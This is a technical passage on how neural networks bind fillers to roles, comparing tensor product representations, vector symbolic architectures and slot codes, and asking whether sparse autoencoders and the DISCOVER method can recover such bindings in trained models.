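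Gayler, in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, calls tensor product implementations "thoroughly impractical" because of this growth. Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs) are a family of codes in which a bound pair has the same length as each of the vectors that went into it. All VSAs apply a function that reduces the outer product to this length, but they differ in which function they use.

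### Circular convolution

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, binds a role c to a filler x by circular convolution:

(c ⊛ x)ⱼ = Σₖ cₖ xⱼ₋ₖ, with subscripts that wrap round after n − 1

For vectors with three numbers, the bound vector is

- t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₂x₁ + c₁x₂
- t₁ = c₁x₀ + c₀x₁ + c₂x₂
- t₂ = c₂x₀ + c₁x₁ + c₀x₂

The nine products on the right are the nine entries of the outer product, each appearing exactly once. Circular convolution therefore sums the entries of Smolensky's table along wrapped diagonals. This is a fixed linear compression from n² numbers to n, so many different tables give the same vector.

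Unbinding uses a rearranged copy of the role vector, c*, which keeps the first number in place and reverses the rest. For example, (c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃) becomes (c₀, c₃, c₂, c₁). If the numbers in each vector are independent and random with mean 0 and variance 1/n, then c* ⊛ (c ⊛ x) is x plus noise. Plate calculates that the noise in each number has variance (n − 1)/n², almost the same as the variance of the numbers in x, so the result is about half noise even with a single pair.

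A clean-up memory is a separate store of every filler the system might need, and it returns the one that best matches the noisy vector. In his simulations, Plate kept the fillers in an array and compared the noisy vector with each of them by inner product. Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts describe a test of the method in which the clean-up memory held several thousand vectors of 512 numbers each.

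The bound vector therefore only has to contain enough information to tell the right filler from the others. Plate gives the example of three pairs chosen from 1,024 items, which take slightly less than 2 × 3 × log₂ 1,024 = 60 bits to specify, and says a vector of 512 numbers can store them comfortably. To see why, suppose all the items have length 1. The right filler's inner product with the noisy vector is about 1. A wrong filler's inner product is typically about √(4/512), or 0.09, positive or negative, and the highest among the 1,023 wrong fillers should be around 0.3.

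Nesting now adds no length to the vector. The code for "Mark ate the fish" is as long as any other, so it can be a filler in the code for "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish". To find out who ate, a system can unbind the effect and then the eater without any clean-up in between. It can also clean up the intermediate result first, which is slower but less noisy and requires the whole inner clause to be in the clean-up memory.

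But circular convolution gives the same result in any order, so "the agent of the object" and "the object of the agent" get the same role vector. Plate mostly avoids this confusion by giving each verb its own role vectors, but it can still occur when a verb appears inside two clauses with the same verb.

A bound pair also doesn't resemble its parts. The expected inner product of c ⊛ x with x is zero, so comparing the vector for *cats* directly with the code for "cats chase dogs" won't show that *cats* is there. In the plain sum, *cats* is easy to find, but its role isn't stored.

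### Multiplying signs and comparing bits

Gayler uses vectors whose entries are all 1 or −1 and binds them by multiplying entry by entry, which keeps only the main diagonal of the outer product. Since 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1, multiplying by the role again undoes the binding. If the role is (1, −1, 1, −1) and the filler is (1, 1, −1, −1), binding them gives (1, −1, −1, 1), and multiplying that by the role returns the filler exactly.

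Adding several pairs introduces noise. Multiplying the sum by the subject role gives the subject's filler plus subject role × object role × object's filler. If the vectors are random, this extra term is a random pattern of signs, and a clean-up memory can still identify the subject's filler.

Self-inverse roles can cancel in nested structures. In "Owls know that mice think that cats chase dogs", *cats* is the subject of an object of an object. Its binding is *cats* × subject × object × object. The two object roles cancel, leaving *cats* × subject, which puts *cats* at the top level with *owls*. Gayler protects embedded material with a permutation, a fixed shuffling of the entries. If the code shuffles each clause before binding it to a role, the two object vectors no longer match, so they don't cancel.

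Gayler uses the same operation for a problem that has no obvious roles. The sum little × star + red × star equals (little + red) × star, which could equally describe one star that is little and red. To keep two stars distinct, Gayler gives each its own identity by describing it with a list of role-filler pairs and multiplying the list by a shuffled copy of itself. Two stars with the same properties still get the same vector.

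Pentti Kanerva's binary codes replace the signs with zeros and ones, and multiplication with exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. In the version that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, a fixed permutation P first shuffles one of the vectors:

r = x ⊕ P(y)

XORing r with P(y) recovers x. XORing r with x gives P(y), and undoing the shuffle recovers y. For example, if x = 1010, y = 0110 and P moves every bit one place to the right, with the last bit going to the front, then P(y) = 0011 and r = x ⊕ P(y) = 1001. XORing r with x gives 0011, and shifting it back gives 0110, which is y. Without the shuffle, (x, y) and (y, x) would have the same code, and binding any vector to itself would give all zeros.

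The binary code stores several pairs by taking a majority vote at each position. With three random pairs, each bit of the result matches the corresponding bit of any one pair three quarters of the time. After unbinding, a 512-bit vector therefore matches the right filler in about 384 places, compared with about 256 (give or take 11) for a wrong filler.

### Sparse block codes

The vectors in these schemes are dense, with few or no zeros, but patterns of brain activity are often sparse. In *Variable Binding for Sparse Distributed Representations*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2020) therefore looked for a binding operation that combines two sparse vectors into one of the same length and sparsity. Entry-by-entry multiplication leaves almost no nonzero entries, while circular convolution leaves too many.

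One binding operation that works well needs sparse block codes, which are vectors whose N entries are divided into K equal blocks, with exactly one active entry in each block. Binding two of these vectors means adding the positions of their active entries block by block, wrapping round at the end of the block. Unbinding means subtracting the positions in the same way. For example, with three blocks of eight positions numbered from 0 to 7, the role might have its active entries at (2, 5, 7) and the filler at (4, 6, 3). The sums are (6, 11, 10), which wrap round to (6, 3, 2). Subtracting the role's positions gives (4, −2, −5), which wraps round to (4, 6, 3), the filler.

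This is circular convolution within each block, and it recovers a single pair without loss. Frady and colleagues compared it with the alternatives by binding, adding between 0 and 16 other items, unbinding, and measuring the correlation with the original. Block codes did best. They also tested a method for sparse vectors without blocks, which samples part of the outer product and applies a threshold. This method kept the result sparse on average but was always somewhat lossy, because some active entries in the input did not affect any active entry in the output.

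The disadvantage of block codes is that they allow far fewer distinct patterns than sparse vectors in general, for the same N and K. Adding several role-filler pairs also puts several active entries in a block, so the sum is less sparse than each pair.

### How many pairs fit

To compare the four schemes, we store three role-filler pairs in a vector of 512 numbers, unbind one role, and score every possible filler against the result. The right filler's lead is the difference between its expected score and the wrong fillers' average score, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong fillers' scores. We calculate this lead for random vectors.

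| Scheme | Error with a single pair | Lead with three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Circular convolution (Plate) | Noise about as large as the filler | 11 |
| Multiplying signs (Gayler) | None | 13 |
| XOR with majority vote (Kanerva) | None | 11 |
| Block code, 32 blocks of 16 (Frady and colleagues) | None | 13 |

The leads are similar because all four depend mainly on √(N/k), where k is the number of pairs. At a fixed error rate, the number of pairs that fit is therefore roughly proportional to the length of the vector. With 50 pairs in 512 numbers, the sign code's lead falls to about 3.2. The highest-scoring of 1,023 wrong fillers will typically be just as far above average, so errors would be common. Wattenberg and Viégas say that the binary scheme needs extremely large vectors, which is true for large structures but not for a single short clause.

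More complicated queries use up capacity faster. Frady and colleagues consider the question "What's the dollar of Mexico?". A record for each country binds its name, capital and currency to three roles. Unbinding the United States record from the Mexico record gives a vector that maps Washington to Mexico City and the dollar to the peso. Binding the dollar to that vector then gives a noisy version of the peso's vector. But combining two records with R pairs each produces R² terms, so for vectors of N numbers the squared signal-to-noise ratio is N/R². With 512 numbers, it is about 57 for three pairs per record and 1.3 for twenty. Querying a single twenty-pair record for its currency would give about 512/20, or 26.

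A TPR can store simple pairs more accurately in the same space. With 512 numbers, it can bind eight 64-number fillers to eight independent 8-number roles and recover every filler exactly. Plate accepts that matrix codes have a higher capacity for pairs. A fixed length lets a bound structure become a filler itself without the vector growing, but this matters less in a network that only needs to keep track of a subject and an object.

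### What dense binding does to sparse vectors

The fixed length is partly a matter of how one describes the vectors. Frady and colleagues suppose that each dense vector is a sparse sum of dictionary directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Write x = Φa and y = Ψb, where the columns of Φ and Ψ are the dictionary directions and a and b are the sparse lists of weights. Binding x and y by entry-by-entry multiplication (⊙) gives

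(x ⊙ y)ᵢ = (Σₗ Φᵢₗ aₗ)(Σₖ Ψᵢₖ bₖ) = Σₗₖ (Φᵢₗ Ψᵢₖ)(aₗ bₖ)

The weights on the right, aₗbₖ, are the entries of the outer product of a and b. So the dense binding that seemed to keep its length is Smolensky's tensor product when written in terms of the sparse lists. If each dictionary has 1,000 directions and 10 are active in each vector, the bound vector is a sum of 100 active pair directions out of 1,000,000 possible ones. The same holds for circular convolution, because a Fourier transform turns it into entry-by-entry multiplication.

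Compressed sensing addresses whether the long list can be recovered from the short vector. Frady and colleagues show that the pair directions are too dependent on one another to allow recovery of every list with K² active entries, where K is the number active in each original vector. But lists that come from binding are outer products of two sparse lists, and these may still be recoverable. In simulations with random dictionaries, when the dense vector had between 40 and 140 numbers, the sparse lists for x and y could be recovered but their outer product couldn't. Above 140, the outer product could be recovered too.

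The growth is much smaller when each role is one fixed vector instead of a combination of features. The sum of L bound pairs then corresponds to L sparse lists placed end to end. The dictionary grows from M fillers to M × L directions, which equals the number of pair features. In this case, Frady and colleagues found that vectors long enough to recover one sparse list were also long enough to recover all L.

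## When is a stored binding a sum of sparse directions?

An SAE reconstructs every activation from one fixed set of directions, so it can display a binding only if the network's code has such a set. Several of the codes that multiply fillers by roles have one. We can identify them by considering each code's ideal dictionary, the smallest set of fixed directions that can reconstruct every activation exactly with few active at a time. Real SAEs fall short of this ideal, but using it lets us separate the limits of a code from the limits of training.

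### Plain addition

The simplest code adds vectors. It represents a picture of a red square as *red* + *square*, and the ideal dictionary has one direction for each colour and one for each shape. It has no direction for "red square", but with one object per picture, red squares can be identified without one. If a latent has strength 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, the strengths of *red* and *square* add up to 2 for a red square and at most 1 for any other object, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out red squares. Adding a filler to a role works the same way, so the dictionary for 10,000 fillers and 50 roles has 10,050 directions.

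*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a two-layer transformer that learned a code of this type for looking up facts. The model gave each fact an address that combined an entity with a relation. According to *relational composition*, a write-up of the same model, the sum of a shared mean, an entity vector and a relation vector accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the average addresses of 1,000 entity-relation pairs. Addition was enough because each address was at its own position and held only one pair.

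The code fails when one vector holds two objects, as it did for "cats chase dogs", because a red square and a blue circle have the same activation as a blue square and a red circle.

An SAE's sparsity penalty can hide this ambiguity. Suppose *red* and *square* are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rebuilding *red* + *square* with two latents takes a total strength of 2, but a single latent pointing along the diagonal needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41. An SAE with a large dictionary that trains mostly on single objects therefore has a reason to learn a "red square" latent, even though the network stores nothing of the kind. On pictures of two objects, that latent is worthless, because the directions satisfy

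red-square + blue-circle = red-circle + blue-square

Either side rebuilds the activation equally well with the same penalty, so the active latents may not match the picture. A latent that responds to red squares in single-object pictures is weak evidence that the network stores bindings. A better test uses pictures that contain something red and something square but no red square.

### Slot matrices and echo features

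Wattenberg and Viégas describe a code that passes each role's filler through its own matrix. If x is the subject's vector and y is the object's, the activation is

r = Ax + By

where A and B are fixed matrices. Suppose x and y are sparse sums over the same concept directions v₁ to vₘ, with strengths aᵢ and bᵢ. Then

r = Σ aᵢ(Avᵢ) + Σ bᵢ(Bvᵢ)

This is still a sparse sum of fixed directions, but there are now 2m possible directions. For example, the concept *cats* has the direction A*cats* when it is the subject and B*cats* when it is the object. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

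The code that doubled the object's vector is a slot code in which A leaves vectors unchanged and B doubles them. Its two echoes of *cats* point the same way, so no latent could separate them. If A and B are large random matrices, Avᵢ and Bvᵢ are nearly perpendicular. Wattenberg and Viégas argue that a capable dictionary-learning algorithm should then find all 2m directions.

Echo features pass the isolation test, because *cats* as subject and *cats* as object have separate latents. But the SAE returns an unordered list of directions, with nothing to link the two echoes of *cats*. To find the links, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that maps many latents onto their echoes. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, there is always a matrix that maps a given set of 4,096 independent directions exactly onto any other 4,096 directions, so a perfect fit is evidence of a link only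 if the matrix also works on concepts not used to fit it.

Attention heads give transformers an obvious way to produce slots, because each head passes information from other positions through its own matrix before adding it to the residual stream. The match is imperfect because each head's matrix has low rank, so it carries only part of a vector, and the architecture doesn't force the outputs of different heads to be nearly perpendicular.

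Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found something close to echo features in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. Their prompts described eight characters in turn, each with one of 15 traits, such as patient or ambitious. From the activation at a full stop in one character's description, linear classifiers could read both that character's trait and the previous character's. The classifiers for the two traits used largely different directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights.

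The echoes did not look like rotated copies of each other. A rotation preserves inner products, so if *patient* and *calm* have similar directions in one slot, their echoes should be similar in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey computed the similarity between every pair of traits in each slot, and the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.34. They compared classifier weights, which also depend on what else varies in the activations, so the stored directions may match better than this correlation suggests. Still, a simple rotation of the current character's directions would not be enough to predict the previous character's.

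### With fixed roles, a tensor product is linear

A TPR multiplies fillers by roles, which seems to take it outside the world of sums. Zhang and McCoy write the activation as

h = W vec(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where vec writes the table as a list, the matrix W turns the list into an activation, and b is a constant vector. For a single pair, the kth number in W vec(f ⊗ r) is

Σᵢⱼ Wₖ,ᵢⱼ fᵢ rⱼ = Σᵢ (Σⱼ Wₖ,ᵢⱼ rⱼ) fᵢ

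The part in brackets doesn't depend on the filler. For a fixed role it is just a number, and these numbers together form a matrix Aᵣ. Therefore

W vec(f ⊗ r) = Aᵣ f

and a TPR with a fixed set of roles is a slot code.

In the earlier example, the subject role was (1, 0) and the object role was (1, 1). The subject's matrix turns a filler (f₁, f₂) into (f₁, 0, f₂, 0), and the object's matrix turns the same filler into (f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂). With *cats* = (2, 1) and *dogs* = (1, 3), "cats chase dogs" without its verb is (2, 0, 1, 0) + (1, 1, 3, 3) = (3, 1, 4, 3). This is the same list as before.

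Conversely, any slot code is a TPR in which each slot's role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and W is the slot matrices placed side by side. If the role vectors have fewer entries than there are slots, each Aᵣ must be a weighted sum of a few shared matrices, with the entries of r as the weights, so similar roles get similar matrices.

Most of the VSAs also reduce to slots. For a fixed role, circular convolution multiplies the filler by a matrix whose columns are shifted copies of the role. Gayler's sign multiplication uses a diagonal matrix of the role's signs. In a sparse block code, the role's matrix shifts the positions within each block. Adding bound pairs then gives a sum of fixed directions, one for each pair.

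Kanerva's binary code is a partial exception because it takes a majority vote instead of a sum. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, the majority of three bound pairs p, q and s is (p + q + s − pqs)/2 in every position. The result still contains the three pairs' directions at half strength. But the product pqs is different for every combination of pairs, so a dictionary of pairs leaves about a quarter of the vector's squared length unexplained.

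A multiplicative binding can still be a sum of fixed directions. Whether that sum is sparse depends on whether one of the two factors comes from a short, fixed list. If the role is itself a sparse sum of features, the number of active directions is the product of the numbers of active features in the two factors, as Frady and colleagues showed, so the sum is no longer very sparse.

### Building a latent for a pair

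Zhang and McCoy show how to construct a latent for one particular binding from a fitted TPR. Take a filler f⋆ and a role j with unbinding vector uⱼ. The latent's encoder is

d = (W⁺)ᵀ(uⱼ ⊗ f⋆), with constant c = −dᵀb

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, which undoes W as nearly as possible. The latent's strength is max(0, dᵀh + c). The formula combines three steps.

1. Subtract b from the activation and apply W⁺, which recovers the table E.
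2. Multiply the table by uⱼ, which gives the filler in role j.
3. Take the inner product of that filler with f⋆.

All three steps are linear, so a single direction can combine them, and the score approximates f⋆ᵀEuⱼ. Zhang and McCoy complete the SAE by making one such latent for every pair and using the pseudoinverse of the whole encoder as the decoder.

The score is the inner product of f⋆ with the filler in role j, so a high score does not always mean that the filler is f⋆. In the example, the unbinding vector for the subject is (1, −1) and *cats* = (2, 1), so the encoder for *cats* as subject is (2, −2, 1, −1), with the table written row by row. The score is 6 − 2 + 4 − 3 = 5 on "cats chase dogs", (3, 1, 4, 3), and also 6 − 4 + 4 − 1 = 5 on "dogs chase cats", (3, 2, 4, 1). Unbinding recovers the correct subject both times, but *dogs* happens to have the same inner product with *cats* as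 *cats* has with itself.

Fillers that are nearly perpendicular and of equal length avoid this. Otherwise, a designer can replace f⋆ with a vector whose dot product is 1 with *cats* and 0 with *dogs*, such as (0.6, −0.2). The encoder becomes (0.6, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2), which scores the two sentences 1 and 0.

Step 1 can also fail, because W may compress the table. In one of Zhang and McCoy's experiments, the table had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the activation had 256 numbers, so no matrix could recover every possible table from its activation. A regularised pseudoinverse still worked. They suggest, without claiming to have explained it, that the tables in use may not fill the whole space. A count of dimensions supports this suggestion, because the sequences had six positions with 20 possible tokens each, so apart from the fixed markers at each end, their tables span at most 120 dimensions, well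 below 256.

### What a dictionary of pairs costs

The ideal dictionary for a TPR has one direction per filler-role pair, so 10,000 fillers and 50 roles require 500,000 directions. The TPR itself uses only 10,050 filler and role vectors, plus W and b. Zhang and McCoy call the number of atomic pair concepts that natural language would need "hopelessly large".

That may be too pessimistic, because fillers can share properties. If *cats* is *animal* + *small* + *furry*, then Aᵣ*cats* is Aᵣ*animal* + Aᵣ*small* + Aᵣ*furry*, since Aᵣ is linear. A dictionary covering 1,000 properties in 50 roles needs 50,000 directions. It can also partly describe an unusual filler. If an okapi is the object of a sentence, the common latent for "animal as object" would activate, even if the SAE never learned a latent for *okapi* as object.

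The number of dimensions an activation needs also grows slowly with the size of the dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses results from compressed sensing to estimate how many dimensions are needed to read a million concepts of which 100 are active. An algorithm that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs about 920, while a linear readout needs about 20,000. With 20 active directions, the same formulas give about 120 dimensions for 10,000 fillers and 200 for 500,000 pairs with a sparse search, and about 830 and 1,350 with a linear readout. These estimates ignore constant factors and assume random directions, but they suggest that a dictionary 50 times larger needs less than twice as many dimensions, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size.

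Learning the dictionary is much harder than using a known one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues created data from known concepts and tested methods on combinations absent from the training data. For example, training might include concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. When they supplied the true dictionary, a sparse search gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every scale they tried. SAEs learned directions that were substantially wrong, and replacing the SAE's encoder with the sparse search did not fix this. A classical dictionary-learning method did better on small problems but also deteriorated at 5,000 to 10,000 concepts. A dictionary of 500,000 pairs would be at least 50 times larger than the dictionaries in those tests.

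Rare combinations make this worse. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring architecture", *inspiring* and *architecture* may each be common enough for an SAE to find, while the combination is too rare. If each occurs in one activation in 1,000, independently of the other, 100 million activations contain 100,000 examples of each but only 100 of the pair. Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for features that exist in a network but that the usual methods can't find.

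For some pairs, more data of the same kind won't help. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If *owls* appears only as an object in the training data, a latent that responds to it could stand for *owls* or for *owls* as object. The difference would matter only when *owls* appeared as a subject.

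Nesting multiplies the number of roles. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a code for trees in which a parent with children c₁ and c₂ has the vector M₁c₁ + M₂c₂. The left child of the right child then contributes M₂M₁ times its vector, while the right child of the left child contributes M₁M₂ times its vector. These products generally differ, so each path through the tree gives a filler a separate echo, with its own direction. With two branches and up to five levels there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 paths, so 10,000 fillers have 620,000 pair directions, all produced with only two matrices.

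### Pairs that differ only in role

The pair directions in a TPR also overlap in an awkward way. For vectors of length 1, before W acts on the table, the inner product of two pairs is

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

Suppose different fillers have inner products of at most 0.05, but the subject and object roles are fairly similar, with an inner product of 0.5. *Cats* as subject and *dogs* as object then overlap by at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, while *cats* as subject and *cats* as object overlap by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. To show a binding, an SAE must therefore separate the directions for the same filler in different roles, which are the easiest to confuse.

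*Sparse representation of solutions of Kronecker product systems* (Jokar and Mehrmann, 2009) proves the general result that the largest overlap in a dictionary of products is the largest overlap among the fillers or among the roles, whichever is greater. A standard guarantee is that a search for the solution with the smallest total strength also finds the sparsest one if fewer than (1 + 1/M)/2 directions are active, where M is the largest overlap. This guarantee covers ten active directions for the fillers alone, where M = 0.05, but only one for the pairs, where M = 0.5.

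This is a worst-case guarantee, and recovery often succeeds well beyond it. Jokar and Mehrmann also show that if the matrix of role vectors is invertible, similar roles don't reduce the number of pairs that a noiseless activation uniquely determines. But in practice, activations also contain other content, and similar roles make their unbinding vectors sensitive to that content.

Similar roles also make an SAE with limited capacity more likely to ignore them, because doing so adds little reconstruction error. Let the subject and object roles have length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, and let ρ be their average. The squared length of ρ is 0.95, and each role differs from ρ by a vector of squared length 0.05. Suppose an SAE has a single latent for each filler, with direction f ⊗ ρ. If the fillers are perpendicular and we ignore the verb, this SAE would explain 95% of the squared length of "cats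 chase dogs". But it would produce the same reconstruction, *cats* ⊗ ρ + *dogs* ⊗ ρ, for "dogs chase cats", because the binding is entirely in the 5% it fails to reconstruct.

An SAE could eliminate the error by splitting *cats* into two latents, one for each role, without activating more latents on any sentence. However, the split takes up an extra place in the dictionary and removes only 5% of the squared length each time *cats* appears. Using that place for a concept the dictionary lacks would remove all of that concept's squared length. By this estimate, splitting *cats* is worthwhile only if *cats* is more than 20 times as frequent as the missing concept. Latents for specific roles should therefore appear first for very common concepts, and an SAE can have a high reconstruction score without capturing any bindings.

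*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) identifies overlap and infrequent activation as the conditions in which SAEs recover features poorly. Pair features tend to have both properties. In the paper's own method, BeFOND, latents that could explain the same part of an activation compete over several steps instead of being computed by an encoder, and the learning rule compensates for the slow learning of rare features. On synthetic data, BeFOND recovered dictionaries better than ordinary SAEs did, and its advantage grew as superposition increased. Some of the difficulty of learning a pair dictionary may therefore come from current training methods.

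### Bindings that depend on matching tags

A network can also bind features by giving them the same tag. It might store a red square and a blue circle as

red ⊗ t₁ + square ⊗ t₁ + blue ⊗ t₂ + circle ⊗ t₂

The tags have no meaning of their own, so exchanging t₁ and t₂ gives another vector for the same picture. A picture of a red circle and a blue square also has two possible vectors. The two vectors for the first picture have the same sum as the two for the second, because each sum contains every colour and shape once with each tag. No linear probe can therefore score both vectors for the first picture positive and both vectors for the second negative, for the same reason that no probe could read the doubling code.

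A decoder can check whether *red* and *square* are bound together by unbinding each to get its tag and taking the inner product of the two tags. If different tags are perpendicular and every tag has length 1, the result is 1 when the tags match and 0 when they don't. Each unbinding is linear in the activation, so the inner product is quadratic. The ideal dictionary has latents such as "*red* with tag 1" and "*square* with tag 1" but none for a red square, so a reader has to notice that the tags match.

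The vision model DINOv2-Large shows the pattern expected from a code like this. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave it generated pictures of 18 objects each, with colours and shapes chosen from eight of each. They then trained probes to determine which objects were present from the model's summary token, a single vector for the whole picture. Knowing which colours and shapes are in a picture leaves about 33 bits of uncertainty about how they combine. Linear probes recovered 0.8% of this binding information, quadratic probes 37.9%, and a much larger neural network 42.4%.

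The figure for linear probes is too low, because Huang and colleagues subtracted the information about colours and shapes that a quadratic probe had found. Subtracting what a linear probe found gives about 9%. The gap is still large, which is evidence against an easily separable direction for each combination of colour and shape. A simpler quadratic probe did almost as well as the full one. It multiplied one projection for the colour by another for the shape, and used the same projections for every object. Comparing tags would produce this result, but other codes could too. Huang and colleagues did not look for tags or test whether the model uses the information.

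By contrast, a probe that used the vectors for all the small patches of the image, and first selected the relevant ones, recovered 94.1% of the binding information. The vector for a patch that contains only one object doesn't have to encode two, so a plain sum of directions would be enough there.

Tags are harder to find if the network makes new ones for every input. Suppose the vector at the word "red" is *red* + t and the vector at the word "square" is *square* + t, where t is a random vector that never occurs again. An SAE can learn *red* and *square*, but a feature for t would not help on any other input, so t ends up in the reconstruction error. Language models appear to use such tags, known as binding IDs, to connect words at different positions. Wattenberg and Viégas note that binding IDs need only be far enough apart to distinguish, and there is no reason for them to form clusters,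 so dictionary learning and linear probes may find no useful signal.

A binding might also be stored as a pointer, in which one token's vector includes the position of another token. Positions recur, so an SAE could learn a latent for "linked to position 7". That latent would be stable, but identifying the linked word would still require looking up the word at position 7.

### Order in the strengths

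In the code that doubled the object's vector, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" differ only in the strengths of their latents. *Order by Scale* reports that a small attention-only transformer used this kind of code, storing order in relative magnitudes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* warns that a latent's value can be meaningful, as well as whether it is active.

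A threshold on one latent may not be enough to read the value. If the length of the whole activation varies, "cats chase dogs" could have strengths of 1 for *cats* and 2 for *dogs* in one text, while "dogs chase cats" has 0.5 for *dogs* and 1 for *cats* in another. *Cats* has strength 1 both times but is the subject only in the first. Reading the order requires comparing the two strengths, which the usual practice of labelling latents one at a time leaves out.

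The table lists the ideal dictionary for each code and what a reader of its latents would lose.

| Code | What the ideal dictionary contains | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition, one pair per vector | A direction for each filler and each role | Nothing |
| Plain addition, several pairs per vector | The same directions | Which filler has which role, for any decoder |
| Slot matrices | An echo of each concept for each slot | The link between echoes of the same concept |
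| Tensor product or circular convolution with fixed roles | A direction for each filler-role pair | The shared filler and role vectors, and in practice the rare pairs |
| Tags that recur across inputs | A direction for each concept with each tag | The match between tags, unless the reader compares latents |
| New tags for every input | A direction for each concept, none for the tags | The binding, which stays in the reconstruction error |
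| Relative strength | A direction for each concept | The order, unless the reader compares strengths |

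## Do trained networks store role-filler structure?

Training doesn't force a network to adopt any of these codes. A method called DISCOVER tests for a tensor product by fitting one to a network's activations, then checking whether the network still works when the approximation replaces them. McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky introduced the method in a 2018 study of recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector after each item.

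A recurrent network that reverses lists turns Q M Z into Z M Q. Its encoder converts the list into one vector, and its decoder produces the reversed list from that vector. The DISCOVER method has four steps.

1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule for giving each letter a role. In a left-to-right scheme, Q is first, M is second and Z is third.
2. Give every letter and every role a vector of adjustable numbers, and compute W vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b, where W and b are adjustable too.
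3. Adjust all these numbers on training lists until the result is as close as possible to the encoder's vector.
4. On new lists, give the decoder the imitation instead of the encoder's vector, and count how often it writes the whole answer correctly.

Step 4 is needed because a fit can be numerically close to the original vector and still miss the small part that records order. It can also differ from the original in ways that don't affect the decoder.

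### Letter lists

McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the two ends, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. The networks were a multilayer perceptron, which takes in the whole list at once; a GRU, which is a recurrent network; an ordinary transformer; and a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can access only the vector at the first position. That vector therefore has to store the entire list.

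The bidirectional role scheme, which records a letter's distance from both ends of the list, worked best. With these roles, the decoders averaged more than 99% accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3% in the other, the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists.

Other role schemes often failed. Left-to-right roles generally fit the copying networks and right-to-left roles the reversing ones, but neither fit most of the interleaving networks. A scheme that identified each letter by its two neighbours always did worse than the bidirectional scheme, even though it had 729 roles rather than 21. Giving all the letters the same role, which amounts to plain addition, always fit poorly. Having many parameters is therefore not enough to make a tensor product fit these networks if its roles are wrong.

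When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, plain addition fitted reasonably well. Bidirectional roles still fitted better for most architectures, so some information about order remained. But the decoders relied on it much less, which suggests that networks learn to store positions mainly when their task requires it.

### Sentences in language models

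A language model has an activation for every token, so it isn't obvious which one to imitate. McCoy and colleagues started with the full stop, the earliest position where the whole sentence is available. They tested five layers in each of seven language models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from the activation at the full stop.

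For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", these decoders made no errors at any layer of any model. They usually got more than 85% of word lists and more than 50% of complicated sentences exactly right. The activation at the full stop therefore holds a lot of information about which word was where. DISCOVER with subject, verb and object roles also gave perfect reconstructions for the simple sentences.

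With the complicated sentences, the decoders did better on the imitations than on the real activations. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%, even though the decoder had trained only on real activations. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model stores an imperfect tensor product and that DISCOVER produces a cleaner version of it. They see this as support for Smolensky's view that neural networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them, a middle position in the debate that Fodor and Pylyshyn started. The gain in accuracy is good evidence about what the decoder relied on. But the part of the activation that DISCOVER left out is noise only for reconstructing the sentence, and the language model may use it for something else.

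Zhang and McCoy measured how large that part is. Their sentences all had the form "the linguist will see the student", with 77 nouns and five verbs. R², the share of the variation in the activations that the fit explains, was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which are trained to represent a text as a single vector. For three language models, again at the full stop, it was 0.64 to 0.74. They suggest that the language models score lower because they aren't specifically trained to represent the sentence at the full stop.

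The subject, verb and object determine everything that varies between these sentences, and the fit could give each word in each role its own vector. Unless the fitting procedure fell well short of the best solution, the missing quarter to a third must therefore come from interactions between the words. The representation of "The linguist will see the student" would include a part that isn't a sum of separate contributions from *linguist*, *see* and *student*, and no dictionary of role-filler pairs could capture that part.

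### What a good fit leaves open

With a fixed set of roles, a tensor product is equivalent to one matrix per role. If the filler vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are fillers, and the role vectors at least as many as there are roles, the fit can assign any vector to each role-filler pair, so it can be a dictionary of unrelated pair features.

Several of the fits described above had this freedom. McCoy and colleagues used 100-dimensional filler vectors for the 96 nouns and verbs in their simple sentences, and 300-dimensional ones for the 300 nouns in their word lists. The success of these fits shows that the decoder can treat the activation as a sum of one contribution per word, but not that a word's contributions share anything across roles.

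McCoy and colleagues confirmed this problem with a control experiment. They built an encoder that gave every letter-position pair its own random vector and added the vectors up. A decoder learned to copy lists from these codes with over 99% accuracy. DISCOVER approximated the encoder well, even though the encoder had no filler or role vectors.

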